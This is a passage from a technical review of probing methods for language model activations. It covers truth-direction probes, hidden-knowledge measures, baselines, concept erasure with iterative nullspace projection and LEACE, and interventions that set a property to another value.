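Some of Azaria and Mitchell's false statements were absurd, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". A probe could label that sentence false because its words rarely occur together, even if the model had no representation of what is true. Servedio and colleagues therefore made two harder datasets.

For the first, they kept the templates but chose wrong values to which the model assigned high probability, and dropped facts that it didn't seem to have learned. The false statements were often more probable than the true ones, so a probe could not succeed by preferring probable sentences. The signal was weaker but still present. For Llama-2-7B, accuracy at layer 16 was 74 percent when the probe was trained on the original data and 77 percent when it was trained on the new data, compared with 83 percent in the original test. For OPT-6.7B, accuracy at the best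 layer was 65 percent.

The second dataset consisted of the models' own answers to trivia questions. Servedio and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, had GPT-4o mini grade them, and kept only the questions that the probed model had answered correctly about half the time. Average accuracy was between 55 and 60 percent at every layer they tested, and tuning the threshold didn't improve it.

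This test was much harder than one on an ordinary set of answers, where a probe can do well by detecting hard questions, because most answers to them are wrong. Here each question had about as many right answers as wrong ones, so detecting its difficulty didn't help. The models were also uncertain about these questions, and their activations may have contained little information about the right answer. The result casts doubt on using these probes to check a model's answers, but it doesn't show that the earlier probes had failed to detect anything about truth.

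### One truth direction or several

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tried to explain why some truth probes transfer and others don't. They collected five kinds of claim: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. They also built two tests of lying. In the sycophancy test, a user claims to be an expert and suggests an answer, and the model counts as lying if it drops its original answer to agree. In the expectation-inverted test, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement counts as a lie because it violates the instruction.

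In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of the five kinds of claim transferred well to the other four, but they reached an AUROC of only about 0.55 on the two tests of lying. A single probe trained on all the data did well on all of these. Ying and colleagues concluded that the model has some truth directions that work in all domains, some that work in only one, and others in between. A probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of them, so its failure in other domains doesn't prove that no general direction exists.

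To separate the truth directions that several domains share from those specific to one domain, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what was left, and repeated. The first direction was 85 to 100 percent accurate, depending on the domain. After removing the shared directions, they still found directions that worked well in one domain but were close to chance in the others.

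This is good evidence for domain-specific directions but less convincing evidence for a general one, because a linear probe can add up a separate direction for each domain, just as a coordinate probe can add up directions for countries. Ying and colleagues mention this possibility. Transfer to a domain absent from training is stronger evidence for a general direction, and the five kinds of claim show such transfer.

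In the expectation-inverted dataset, true statements have the label that false statements have elsewhere, so a probe general enough to succeed on all the data can't be detecting literal truth. It may instead detect whether a statement fits what the prompt asked for.

Ying and colleagues could predict how well a probe would transfer by comparing its weights $w_A$ with the weights $w_B$ of a probe trained on the test domain:

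$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations. This measure explained 98 percent of the variation in AUROC between pairs of domains, while the ordinary cosine of the angle between the probes explained 56 percent. The result is less surprising given that the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe is nearly perfect there, another that gives similar scores will do well too. The result is still a good reason not to rely much on raw angles, because two truth directions can be almost perpendicular and still rank statements similarly if they differ mainly in coordinates that hardly vary.

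Chat training seems to make a model represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional claims had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama-70B, but only 0.62 in the chat version. A probe for detecting sycophancy in a chat model therefore needs examples of sycophancy in its training data.

### A definition of hidden knowledge

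In the previous section, a probe ranked answers more reliably than the models' output probabilities did. Gekhman and colleagues based that comparison on a definition of what it means for a model to know an answer. Take a score $S$ that the model's computation assigns to each possible answer, and count how often it puts a correct answer above an incorrect one:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs with } S(\text{correct}) > S(\text{incorrect})}{\text{all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer}}$$

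A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its activations gives a higher average $K$ than every score based only on its output probabilities. One of their examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?", where the B58 is a bus but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Of six candidate answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" are correct, which gives eight pairs. For Gemma-2-9B, the scores were:

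| Score | Highest-ranked answer | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | BMW | 3 of 8 |
| Probability adjusted for length | BMW | 2 of 8 |
| Probability of "True" when asked if the answer is correct | BMW Group and Volvo Buses (tied) | 5 of 8 |
| Linear probe | Volvo Buses | 8 of 8 |

The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of 0.465. With a threshold of 0.5, it would have rejected every answer, although its ranking was perfect. The definition measures only how a probe ranks answers to the same question, so a probe gains nothing by recognising which questions are hard. Gekhman and colleagues kept the people and things in the test facts out of the training facts, so the probe could not learn the test answers from its training labels.

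The probe had an average relative gain of 40 percent over the best of the three output scores, which was always the probability of "True". The choice of baseline matters most for Llama-3-8B, where the gain over the other two scores would have been considerably larger. In a smaller test on Qwen3-32B, the gain was 12.5 percent.

The comparison isn't quite even, because Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on labelled answers but used the output scores without any training. Their definition requires the probe to beat every possible output score, which no experiment can check, and a classifier trained to combine several output scores might close part of the gap. The practical benefit was small. Using the probe to choose the best of 1,000 sampled answers gave an average accuracy of 23.7 percent, compared with 22.3 percent for choosing the most probable one. The probe's accuracy would have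 been 32.0 percent if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

### Comparing the probe with the model's output

A probe with an AUROC of 0.80 is well above chance, but it adds nothing if the model's own confidence predicts errors just as well. Each baseline removes a different explanation for the probe's score:

| Baseline | What a gain over it suggests |
|---|---|
| Guessing | The activations contain some information related to correctness |
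| A classifier that sees only the question | The information isn't just a sign that the question is hard |
| A probe on another model's activations | The information is specific to this model |
| One output score, such as the answer's probability | That score misses something |
| A trained combination of output information | The activations contain something that the output doesn't easily reveal |

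Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) first reported, in *Correctness Is a Direction*, that a difference-of-means direction chose correct answers more often than the model's output probabilities did. They later reversed this conclusion and retitled the paper *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*. The direction still usually outperformed the probability the model gave to each answer's wording, but it generally did worse than the model's own choice when the prompt listed the options with letters. The probability of an answer's wording depends on its length and phrasing as well as on whether it is right, so it understates how well the model's output can identify the right answer.

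Part of a probe's signal may reflect the model's confidence in its output. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* examines this overlap in 14 models, but its probes predict the model's loss on each token of Wikipedia text, not whether a statement is true. The loss is high when the model gave the actual next word a low probability. In GPT-2, the correlation between the probe's score and the loss fell from 0.514 to 0.289 after controlling for the probability of the model's top prediction and the length of the activation vector. Across the 14 models, the reduction averaged 60.3 percent and ranged from 44 to 76 percent. A large overlap is unsurprising, because the loss is calculated from the output probabilities. The overlap could be quite different for a probe that predicts whether a statement is true.

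Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built a much stronger output baseline, a trained classifier that combined the answer, its format and text, the prompt, and signals such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. They then measured how much adding a probe's score raised the AUROC. In one task, the models had to recall catalogue numbers for known computer attacks and software weaknesses, and an error was a number that doesn't exist. The other task used multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. The last column, calculated from their results, gives the gain as a share of the distance between the baseline's AUROC and a perfect score of 1.

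| Model and task | Output baseline | Probe alone | Both | Gain | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 | 24% |

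On the recall task, the probe performs very well alone but adds almost nothing to the baseline. It adds more on multiple choice, although it performs worse alone there. Most of this difference arises because the recall baseline leaves so little room for improvement, since the shares in the last column are much closer together than the gains. The recall baseline is also unusually easy to build. For Qwen, the catalogue number alone gave an AUROC of 0.9826, probably in part because the same numbers could appear in both the training and test sets.

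The multiple-choice result shows that a baseline can miss information in the model's written response. Llama often wrote an explanation along with its chosen letter, but the baseline in the table used only the text of the chosen option. When Li, Ma and Wang added the full response, Llama's gain fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387. About a third of the apparent extra information in the activations was therefore available in the text. The remaining gain was still clearly above zero, so the activations contained some information that even the full-response baseline missed.

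### Comparing the probe with the question

A probe can also predict errors before the model has begun its answer. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, used the activation at the last token of the question to predict whether the answer would be correct. The baselines were classifiers given only the question, using features such as its words, length and topic. One was also given a label for the question's expected difficulty.

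The probe beat the best baseline by about 3 percentage points or less for Qwen3-1.7B on a new set of 784 questions, which was within the variation between test folds. The margin was 21 to 25 points for Llama-3.2-3B on two established sets of trivia questions. Model size doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the margins for Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B differed by less than 2 points. Kazei notes that Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions that it tended to answer confidently but wrongly, while the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such step. That training may have made the signal stronger, though comparing models from different developers can't establish this. Kazei's baselines don't include output confidence, so Llama's large margin doesn't show that its activations contain more information than its output does.

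Another way to control for difficulty is to probe a different model. If model B's activations for a question predict whether model A will answer it correctly, the probe is probably detecting how hard the question is for models in general. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that on standard tests, probes on a model's own activations did no better than probes on another model's. They suspect this is because models tend to get the same questions right, which would hide any information specific to one model. A fairer test would use questions the models disagree on.

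Even a probe that detects something specific to the model may be detecting recall, which can be wrong. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, distinguished false answers that drew on associations the model had learned about the subject from those that did not. Activations for the first kind largely overlapped with those for correct answers, and standard detection methods failed. Activations for the second kind formed separate clusters, which made these answers easy to detect. A truth probe may therefore be least reliable when a model has learned a plausible falsehood, which readers are also most likely to believe.

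## Whether the model uses what a probe can read

A high probe score would be good evidence that a model uses a property if models represented only the properties that helped with their task. To test whether they do, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on data where a property could not help, then probed for that property.

### Properties that the task doesn't need

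The networks took two sentences as input and classified the second as following from the first, contradicting it, or neither. Tense can matter here, since "she left" doesn't follow from "she will leave". Ravichander and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help distinguish the three answers. This left 69,652 training pairs. They made similar datasets in which every subject, or every object, was singular. For comparison, they trained the same networks on random samples of the same size from the original data.

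An MLP probe then had to predict the property from the vectors of other sentences, in which the property did vary. The training and test sentences used different words for the property, so the probe could not succeed by memorising them. The table gives probe accuracy for a bidirectional LSTM that averages its hidden states, with chance at 50 percent.

| Property | Pretrained word vectors: property varied | Pretrained: held constant | Random word vectors: property varied | Random: held constant |
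|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Holding the property constant barely changed probe accuracy, with a largest gap of 2.6 points across the four kinds of network with pretrained vectors. Most of the decodable information came from the pretrained word vectors, but probes still scored above chance on networks that started from random vectors.

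Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task where the answer depended only on whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random. Probes could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less well in networks with smaller hidden states, which have less room for irrelevant information.

These networks were older and simpler than transformers, and they learned a narrow task. Irrelevant properties are harder to find for a language model, because almost anything about a sentence helps to predict some word, as tense helps to predict "yesterday". But the experiments show that a probe's score alone isn't enough to tell whether a network uses a property, even when the probe has not memorised any words.

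### Probe scores and grammar across 32 models

If models rely on the syntax trees that probes find, one might expect models with more accurate trees to make fewer grammatical mistakes. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three probes on each model: the structural probe, a variant that rotates the activations and rescales each coordinate, and a probe that predicts each word's head. They first subtracted the starting vectors from the activations to reduce the influence of word meaning and, for each probe, used the layer where it did best on the treebank.

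They then applied the probes to the grammatical sentence in each BLiMP minimal pair. With one data point per model, they fitted

$$\text{BLiMP accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{share of links found} + \epsilon$$

where BLiMP accuracy is how often the model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

| Probe | Slope $\beta_1$ | p-value | Adjusted $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
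| Rotation and rescaling | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

A slope of 0.133 means that models whose probes find 10 percentage points more links score, on average, 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. The structural probe's score explains about 5 percent of the variation in BLiMP accuracy between models. For subject–verb agreement, where one would expect the tree to matter, all three slopes were slightly negative and far from significant. The only significant results were for agreement between a pronoun such as "themselves" and its noun, where the structural probe had an adjusted $R^2$ of 0.268 and its variant 0.364.

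Agarwal and colleagues are cautious about that exception because of a control experiment. A better model might have both clearer trees and better grammar without one causing the other, so they trained a fourth probe to predict something unrelated to syntax, the distance between two words' context-free GloVe vectors. They used only pairs of words with the same part of speech. This probe's score significantly predicted accuracy on BLiMP's test of irregular forms such as "broke" and "broken". A correlation with accuracy on one grammatical test is therefore weak evidence that the model uses syntax on that test.

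Most links in a sentence have nothing to do with the error being tested, so Agarwal and colleagues also looked at the link that should matter, such as the one between subject and verb, in four difficult sets of minimal pairs. On three of the sets, for most models, the probe's success on that link matched the model's success on the pair only 40 to 60 percent of the time. These figures need to be compared with the match expected by chance, which depends on how often the probe and the model each succeed. If the probe finds 90 percent of the links and the model gets 60 percent of the pairs right, their successes would match 58 percent of the time even if they were unrelated. On whole sentences, only 8 of BLiMP's 67 test sets had at least five models for which the probe found significantly more links in the pairs the model got right.

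The study is good evidence against using a syntax probe to rank models by their grammar, but weaker evidence about whether any one model uses its syntax trees. With 32 data points, the structural probe's slope has a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.30, so there could be no relationship or a fairly substantial one. Most of the models also do well on BLiMP, which leaves little variation to explain. If every model used a tree that was good enough for these short sentences, small differences in probe scores would still not predict BLiMP scores.

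The result also doesn't conflict with the success of Wang and colleagues' grammaticality probe, which learns acceptability directly. A model could represent that a sentence is ungrammatical without making its whole syntax tree easy for a probe to read. Neither study changed any activations, so neither tested whether the model uses the information its probe looked for.

*The Functional Relevance of Probed Information* (Hanna, Zamparelli and Mareček, 2023) studied subject–verb agreement and found that probing metrics could not determine which words' activations held information that affected the model's behaviour.

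### Removing a property from the activations

A more direct test is to remove the property and see whether the model gets worse. *Iterative nullspace projection*, which *Null It Out* (2020) introduced, does this in steps. For a property with two values, such as singular and plural:

1. Train a linear probe on the activations, and call its weights $w$.
2. Subtract the part of each activation that lies along $w$:
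$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$
3. Train a new probe on the edited activations. If it still beats guessing the most common label, remove its direction too.
4. Repeat until no new probe beats that baseline, then run the rest of the model on the edited activations.

One round is rarely enough, because several directions can each carry part of the information. With $K$ labels, each round removes up to $K$ directions, so repeated rounds with a large tag set can remove most of the activation's dimensions.

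*LEACE* (2023) replaces the loop with a single formula. It rests on a theorem that, for any convex loss, such as cross-entropy, a linear probe can't beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation. The "if" direction has a short proof. A linear probe's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class's mean, because the loss is convex. If all the means are equal, the probe gives the same output at each of them, so it can't beat a constant guess of that output.

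To make the means equal while changing the activations as little as possible, LEACE computes

$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W (h - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean and $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. $P$ keeps only the part of the rescaled activation that correlates with the labels, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. The formula subtracts the result from the original activation. For a property with two values, $P$ keeps a single direction.

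LEACE removed information about 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT's representations by erasing 17 directions. Iterative projection erased 360 directions, but a probe could still predict the tags from the remaining representations better than the majority baseline.

The guarantee does not rule out every linear probe. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still have an AUROC above chance when the class means are equal. Suppose three out of four plural nouns score 1, the rest score −3, and every singular noun scores 0. Both classes average 0, but a random plural noun outscores a random singular one 75 percent of the time. Nonlinear information about the property can also remain.

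### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used iterative projection to remove directions from BERT-base's final activations, then measured how well the model could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions, because losing hundreds of dimensions would harm a model whatever those dimensions contained.

For the results in the table, the input included the word to be predicted, so the task was close to copying and the intact model was 94 percent accurate. Accuracies are percentages, and the activations have 768 dimensions.

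| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Phrase start | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Phrase end | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

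Probes could read phrase boundaries with 83 to 85 percent accuracy, against a baseline of about 59, yet removing them did not harm BERT's predictions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal (p = 0.871). Six points are too few to show that the two are unrelated, because only a rank correlation of nearly 0.9 would have been significant. The phrase boundaries are stronger evidence that a property can be easy to read even when the final prediction step doesn't need it. BERT may still use them earlier, since removing them from some middle layers did reduce accuracy when the word to be predicted was hidden.

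The result for dependency labels is weak evidence about syntax, since only 30 dimensions were left and random removal was nearly as harmful. The best evidence that BERT uses what a probe can read comes from removing information about broad part-of-speech tags when it had to predict a hidden word. Accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82 to 17 percent, while random removal left it at 84. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 43 to 34 percent. BERT also began to put content words where function words belonged, such as "rotate" in place of "and", as one would expect if it had lost information about word classes.

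*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated part of the experiment with more precise methods. The table shows word accuracy, again with the word visible.

| Property | Iterative projection | Same number of random directions | LEACE | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.7 | 4.7 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
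| Detailed part of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

In this replication, removing random directions did more damage than iterative projection for two of the three properties, so those two results are not evidence that the model uses those properties. LEACE did more damage than removing random directions for all three. The model therefore seems to use all three properties, but much less than the original figures suggested. For dependency labels, the loss is 7 points instead of 87. Mean projection, a simpler method from *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) that removes differences between class means, also did more damage than its random control in every case.

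As a second check, both studies gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained the prediction step. After LEACE, this raised accuracy to about 97 percent, which suggests that LEACE had removed little else the model needed. But the intact model scored lower than 97 percent, so the labels and retraining must have done more than restore what LEACE removed, and they could hide other damage it caused.

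### Which layer matters

Removing a property from one layer at a time gives different results from probing each layer. When BERT could see the word, both Elazar and colleagues and *LEACE* found that removing part-of-speech information did the most harm at layer 11 of 12, although probes could read it well at much earlier layers. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, removal did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12.

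Part of the late peak may only reflect how few layers are left to recover the removed information. Elazar and colleagues removed broad tags from one layer and trained new probes on the layers above it. When the word was visible, removal from any of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' scores by 6 to 13 points, while removal from higher layers lowered them by 17 to 46. Early layers may look unimportant because later ones can recover the tag from the word and its neighbours.

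*LEACE* also describes a way to prevent recovery, called concept scrubbing. It removes the property from the first layer's input, runs that layer on the edited activations, then does the same for each later layer. Removing part-of-speech information from LLaMA-7B in this way raised the model's loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random removal left it at 0.69. An older removal method raised it to 3.24, probably because it destroyed more useful information along with the part-of-speech information.

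The effect on Pythia-12B was so large that it is hard to interpret. Its loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, while guessing each token from its overall frequency, with no context, gives a loss of 2.66. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should not do worse than that, so some of the damage must come from feeding the layers activations they were never trained to handle.

### Why deleting one direction is not enough

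Many researchers skip the loop and delete only the direction their probe found. If the model's performance barely changes, they conclude that the model doesn't need the property. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses a two-coordinate example to show how this can go wrong. Suppose an activation stores a value $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads only the first copy. Deleting the probe's direction leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one can read $y$ perfectly from the second copy. Whether the model fails depends on which copy it reads, so neither outcome shows whether it needs $y$.

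Jiang tested this on five kinds of small four-layer networks, which learned to track whether a string contained an odd number of ones, to combine a series of permutations, or to count the depth of nested brackets. When Jiang deleted one direction and refitted the probe, its accuracy came within 0.02 of the original (on a scale where chance is 0) in 58 of 60 runs.

For the odd–even and permutation tasks, deleting one direction reduced the networks' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9 percent. Iterative projection reduced it by 78 to 98 percent in nine of the ten combinations of task and network, while deleting equally many random directions reduced it by less than 4 percent. A researcher who had deleted only one direction would have wrongly concluded that the networks did not use information they depended on.

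The opposite error is to read too much into a drop in accuracy. In a transformer that counted brackets, deleting one direction reduced accuracy by about a third, but a new probe could still read the nesting depth perfectly. The drop shows that the network causally relied on that direction, but not that it would fail without the depth information, which was still present.

Which directions a method removes matters more than how many. In the two-coordinate example, the class means differ along $(1, 1)$, and removing that direction would erase both copies. This is why LEACE can remove a two-valued property with one direction, while iterative projection may need dozens. With any method, a researcher can check that the removal worked by training a new probe on the edited activations, which takes little compute.

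Jiang's larger tests used pretrained models with 130 and 160 million parameters, fine-tuned on the same kinds of artificial task. On the odd–even task, removal reduced their accuracy above chance by 89 and 71 percent, but it was usually incomplete, since the probe fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs. The reasoning about what removal can show also applies to grammar in a large language model, but these percentages may not.

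### Setting a property to another value

If a model uses a property, removing it should make the model worse, but many other kinds of damage can also do so. Changing the property to a different value allows a more specific prediction. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) did this for subject–verb agreement, modifying the information in the activations instead of only erasing it. It also cites a 2018 study that used an agreement probe to adjust a language model's hidden states, which changed the model's behaviour and improved its predictions.

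Suppose a GPT-type model reads "The key to the cabinets" and must choose between "is" and "are". (The numbers here are invented.) A probe has found a direction $u$, of length 1, along which singular nouns score about −2 and plural nouns about +2. At layer 5, the activation for "key" scores −1.8. To make it plural, the researcher sets

$$h' = h + \big(2 - (-1.8)\big)\,u = h + 3.8\,u$$

and lets the model continue. Everything perpendicular to $u$ stays the same.

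| Next word | Original | Number set to plural | Random push of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| is | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| are | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| fell | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

If the model uses this direction for agreement, probability should move from "is" to "are". The probability of "fell" should change little, because its form is the same with singular and plural subjects. The random push tests whether any disturbance of the activation would have the same effect. This is a stronger test than the earlier inflection experiment, which flipped the prediction of the probe that supplied the direction, because here the outcome is the model's own next word.

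A failure would be harder to interpret. Attention may already have copied the subject's number to later tokens by layer 5, and changing "key" would then be too late. Repeating the change at earlier layers, or at every token that holds the number, would test this. Results may also depend on the probe. Agarwal and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Tucker, Qian and Levy, which found that interventions guided by syntax probes could change a model's behaviour predictably, but not consistently across models or probes.

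Even a successful intervention can mislead if the model would never produce the edited activation itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls an edited activation divergent when it lies outside the range of natural activations for the intended class. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it is a problem if the edit triggers a "hidden pathway", a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output once the intervention activates it.

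In the agreement example, a unit in a later layer might respond only to number scores above 5, which no real noun reaches. If the researcher set the score for "key" to 6 and that unit made "are" more likely, the verb would change as predicted, but through a mechanism the model doesn't use in ordinary agreement. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that researchers usually can't check for this directly, because nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason.

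Researchers can at least check how unusual the edited activations are. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this for interventions on Gemma 3. The edited activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long. Among pairs of natural activations, 90 percent had a similarity between 0.997 and 1.000 and a length ratio between 0.90 and 1.11. The edited lengths therefore look normal, but a similarity just above 0.99 would be unusually low. A control at the next token is more convincing. Interventions there moved the activations about as far but had markedly different effects on the model's stated confidence, so disturbance alone can't explain the result.

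### Predicting activations from properties

The encoding probe in *Beyond Decodability* is a reversed probe that can show how much of an activation a property accounts for, though not whether the model uses that property. It is a ridge regression that predicts the activation from all the properties at once, and its score is the share of variation left unexplained, $1 - R^2$. The regression then runs again without one group of properties. If the unexplained share rises, that group accounted for variation that the others could not.

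This helps with a problem in much of the evidence on syntax, where a probe may predict a word's grammatical role from the word itself. In BERT, one group of properties described syntax, such as part of speech, dependency label and depth in the tree, and another consisted of context-free word vectors. Removing either group increased the unexplained share, though removing the word vectors increased it more. The activations therefore vary with syntax in ways that the word vectors do not explain. The relative sizes of the two increases are less informative, because they depend on how many numbers describe each group and how much information those numbers carry.

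Ordinary probe scores can't show which kind of information contributes more to a model's activations. In the speech model wav2vec2, probes identified the speaker with 94.5 percent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 percent, each at its best layer. But information about speech sounds contributed more to reconstructing the activations than the speaker's identity did.

A large contribution still doesn't mean that the model uses the property, because later layers may ignore a direction that varies a lot and depend on one that hardly varies.

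### Matching the test to the claim

| Claim | Test | Necessary check |
|---|---|---|
| The property is decodable at this layer | probe on held-out data | baselines, including the input words alone |
| The property accounts for part of the activation | encoding probe | include correlated properties in the regression |
| Models with better probe scores behave better | regression across models | a control probe for an unrelated property |
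| The model relies on this direction | delete the direction | random directions with similar variance |
| The model needs the linearly readable information at this layer | iterative projection or LEACE | a refitted probe fails; random removal does less harm |
| The output follows the property's value | set the property to another value | unrelated outputs stay the same; edited activations look natural |

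Most results in the earlier sections, including those on syntax trees, coordinates and truth directions, support only the claim in the table's first row. Supporting the claims in the lower rows usually requires access to the model's computation and a behaviour that the property should affect. For subject–verb agreement, that behaviour is easy to name. For a place's longitude, a researcher would first have to find a task in which the model needs it, such as saying which of two cities is further east.
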